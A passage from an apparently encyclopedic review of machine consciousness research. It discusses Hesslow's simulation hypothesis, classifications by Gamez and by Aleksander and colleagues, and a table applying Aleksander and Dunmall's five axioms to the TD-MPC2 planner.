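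According to Aleksander and colleagues, Ziemke, who worked on the 2005 robot with Hesslow, thinks researchers have neglected the living body's role in forming a self and in some forms of consciousness. An organism builds and maintains itself, whereas people assemble a robot from parts. The reviewers note that if this difference is crucial, and nobody can build a machine that maintains itself in the same way, only biological machines could be truly conscious. A robot's skill at simulation would then not make it conscious.

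### How reviewers classify the hypothesis

Reviewers have not agreed on how to classify Hesslow's hypothesis. Aleksander and colleagues cite his 2002 paper as an example of "the simulation approach to consciousness" while discussing Domenico Parisi, who argues that robots begin to have a mental life when they can trigger their own internal images. The reviewers add that an account of conscious mental life would probably also have to explain how such images become part of an overall presentation of the world. Hesslow's chain explains how one view leads to another, but not how the sight of the lifts, the sound of the ward and a worry about being late combine into a single experience.

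Gamez divides research on machine consciousness into four kinds: machines that behave as conscious beings do, machines with cognitive abilities associated with consciousness, machines with an architecture that some theory links to consciousness, and machines that have experiences. He places the 2005 Khepera in the second kind, under "imagination", and Shanahan's robot in the first three. Shanahan's robot differs from the Khepera in having a workspace, which Gamez counts as an architecture linked to consciousness, whereas he treats simulation as an ability that often accompanies consciousness. Hesslow and Jirenhed's claim about subjective experience would belong to the fourth kind.

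Gamez warns against moving too easily from one kind to another. A computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold, and it may model imagination without having any experiences. He slightly overstates the 2005 robot's results when he says that it showed how imagination could improve a robot's performance. The robot's predictions could replace the sensor for a while but did not make it drive better.

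Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall proposed a list of five features in 2003 that they consider minimally necessary for consciousness. Imagination is one of them, so on their view simulation is part of what a conscious system needs but not enough by itself. Shanahan says that his design satisfies all five. The table applies the list, as Gamez reports it, to TD-MPC2, the planner that imagines thousands of short futures before each action:

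| Feature | Requirement | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Perceptual states that represent things in the world and where they are | Partly: its latent state need not preserve where things are |
| Imagination | Recalling parts of the world, or creating sensations like them | Yes, if a predicted latent state can count as a sensation |
| Attention | Selecting which parts of the world to depict or imagine | No: it predicts the whole latent state at every step |
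| Planning | Control over sequences of states in order to plan actions | Yes |
| Emotion | Affective states that evaluate plans and determine the action | In function only: predicted rewards and values do the evaluating |

The planner does fairly well on these tests, but this is weak evidence that it is conscious. It meets the tests for imagination and planning because its designers built it to predict and plan, and its predicted rewards count as emotions only in the sense that Shanahan's "punish" neurons do. Aleksander treats the list as preliminary, and passing all five would not settle the matter even among people who favor such tests. Gamez reports that Aleksander and Helen Morton later added a condition, that the system must represent how the world seems from its own point of view, and argued that the global workspace architecture fails it.

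TD-MPC2 does worse by the standard of global workspace theory. Several of its networks, including those that predict rewards, estimate values and suggest actions, receive the same latent state, which is a little like a broadcast. But no specialised processes compete to determine what that state contains. Imagined sequences of actions do compete, but only to determine what the planner does next. No imagined future gains access to the rest of the system, whereas the red cylinder did in Shanahan's robot.
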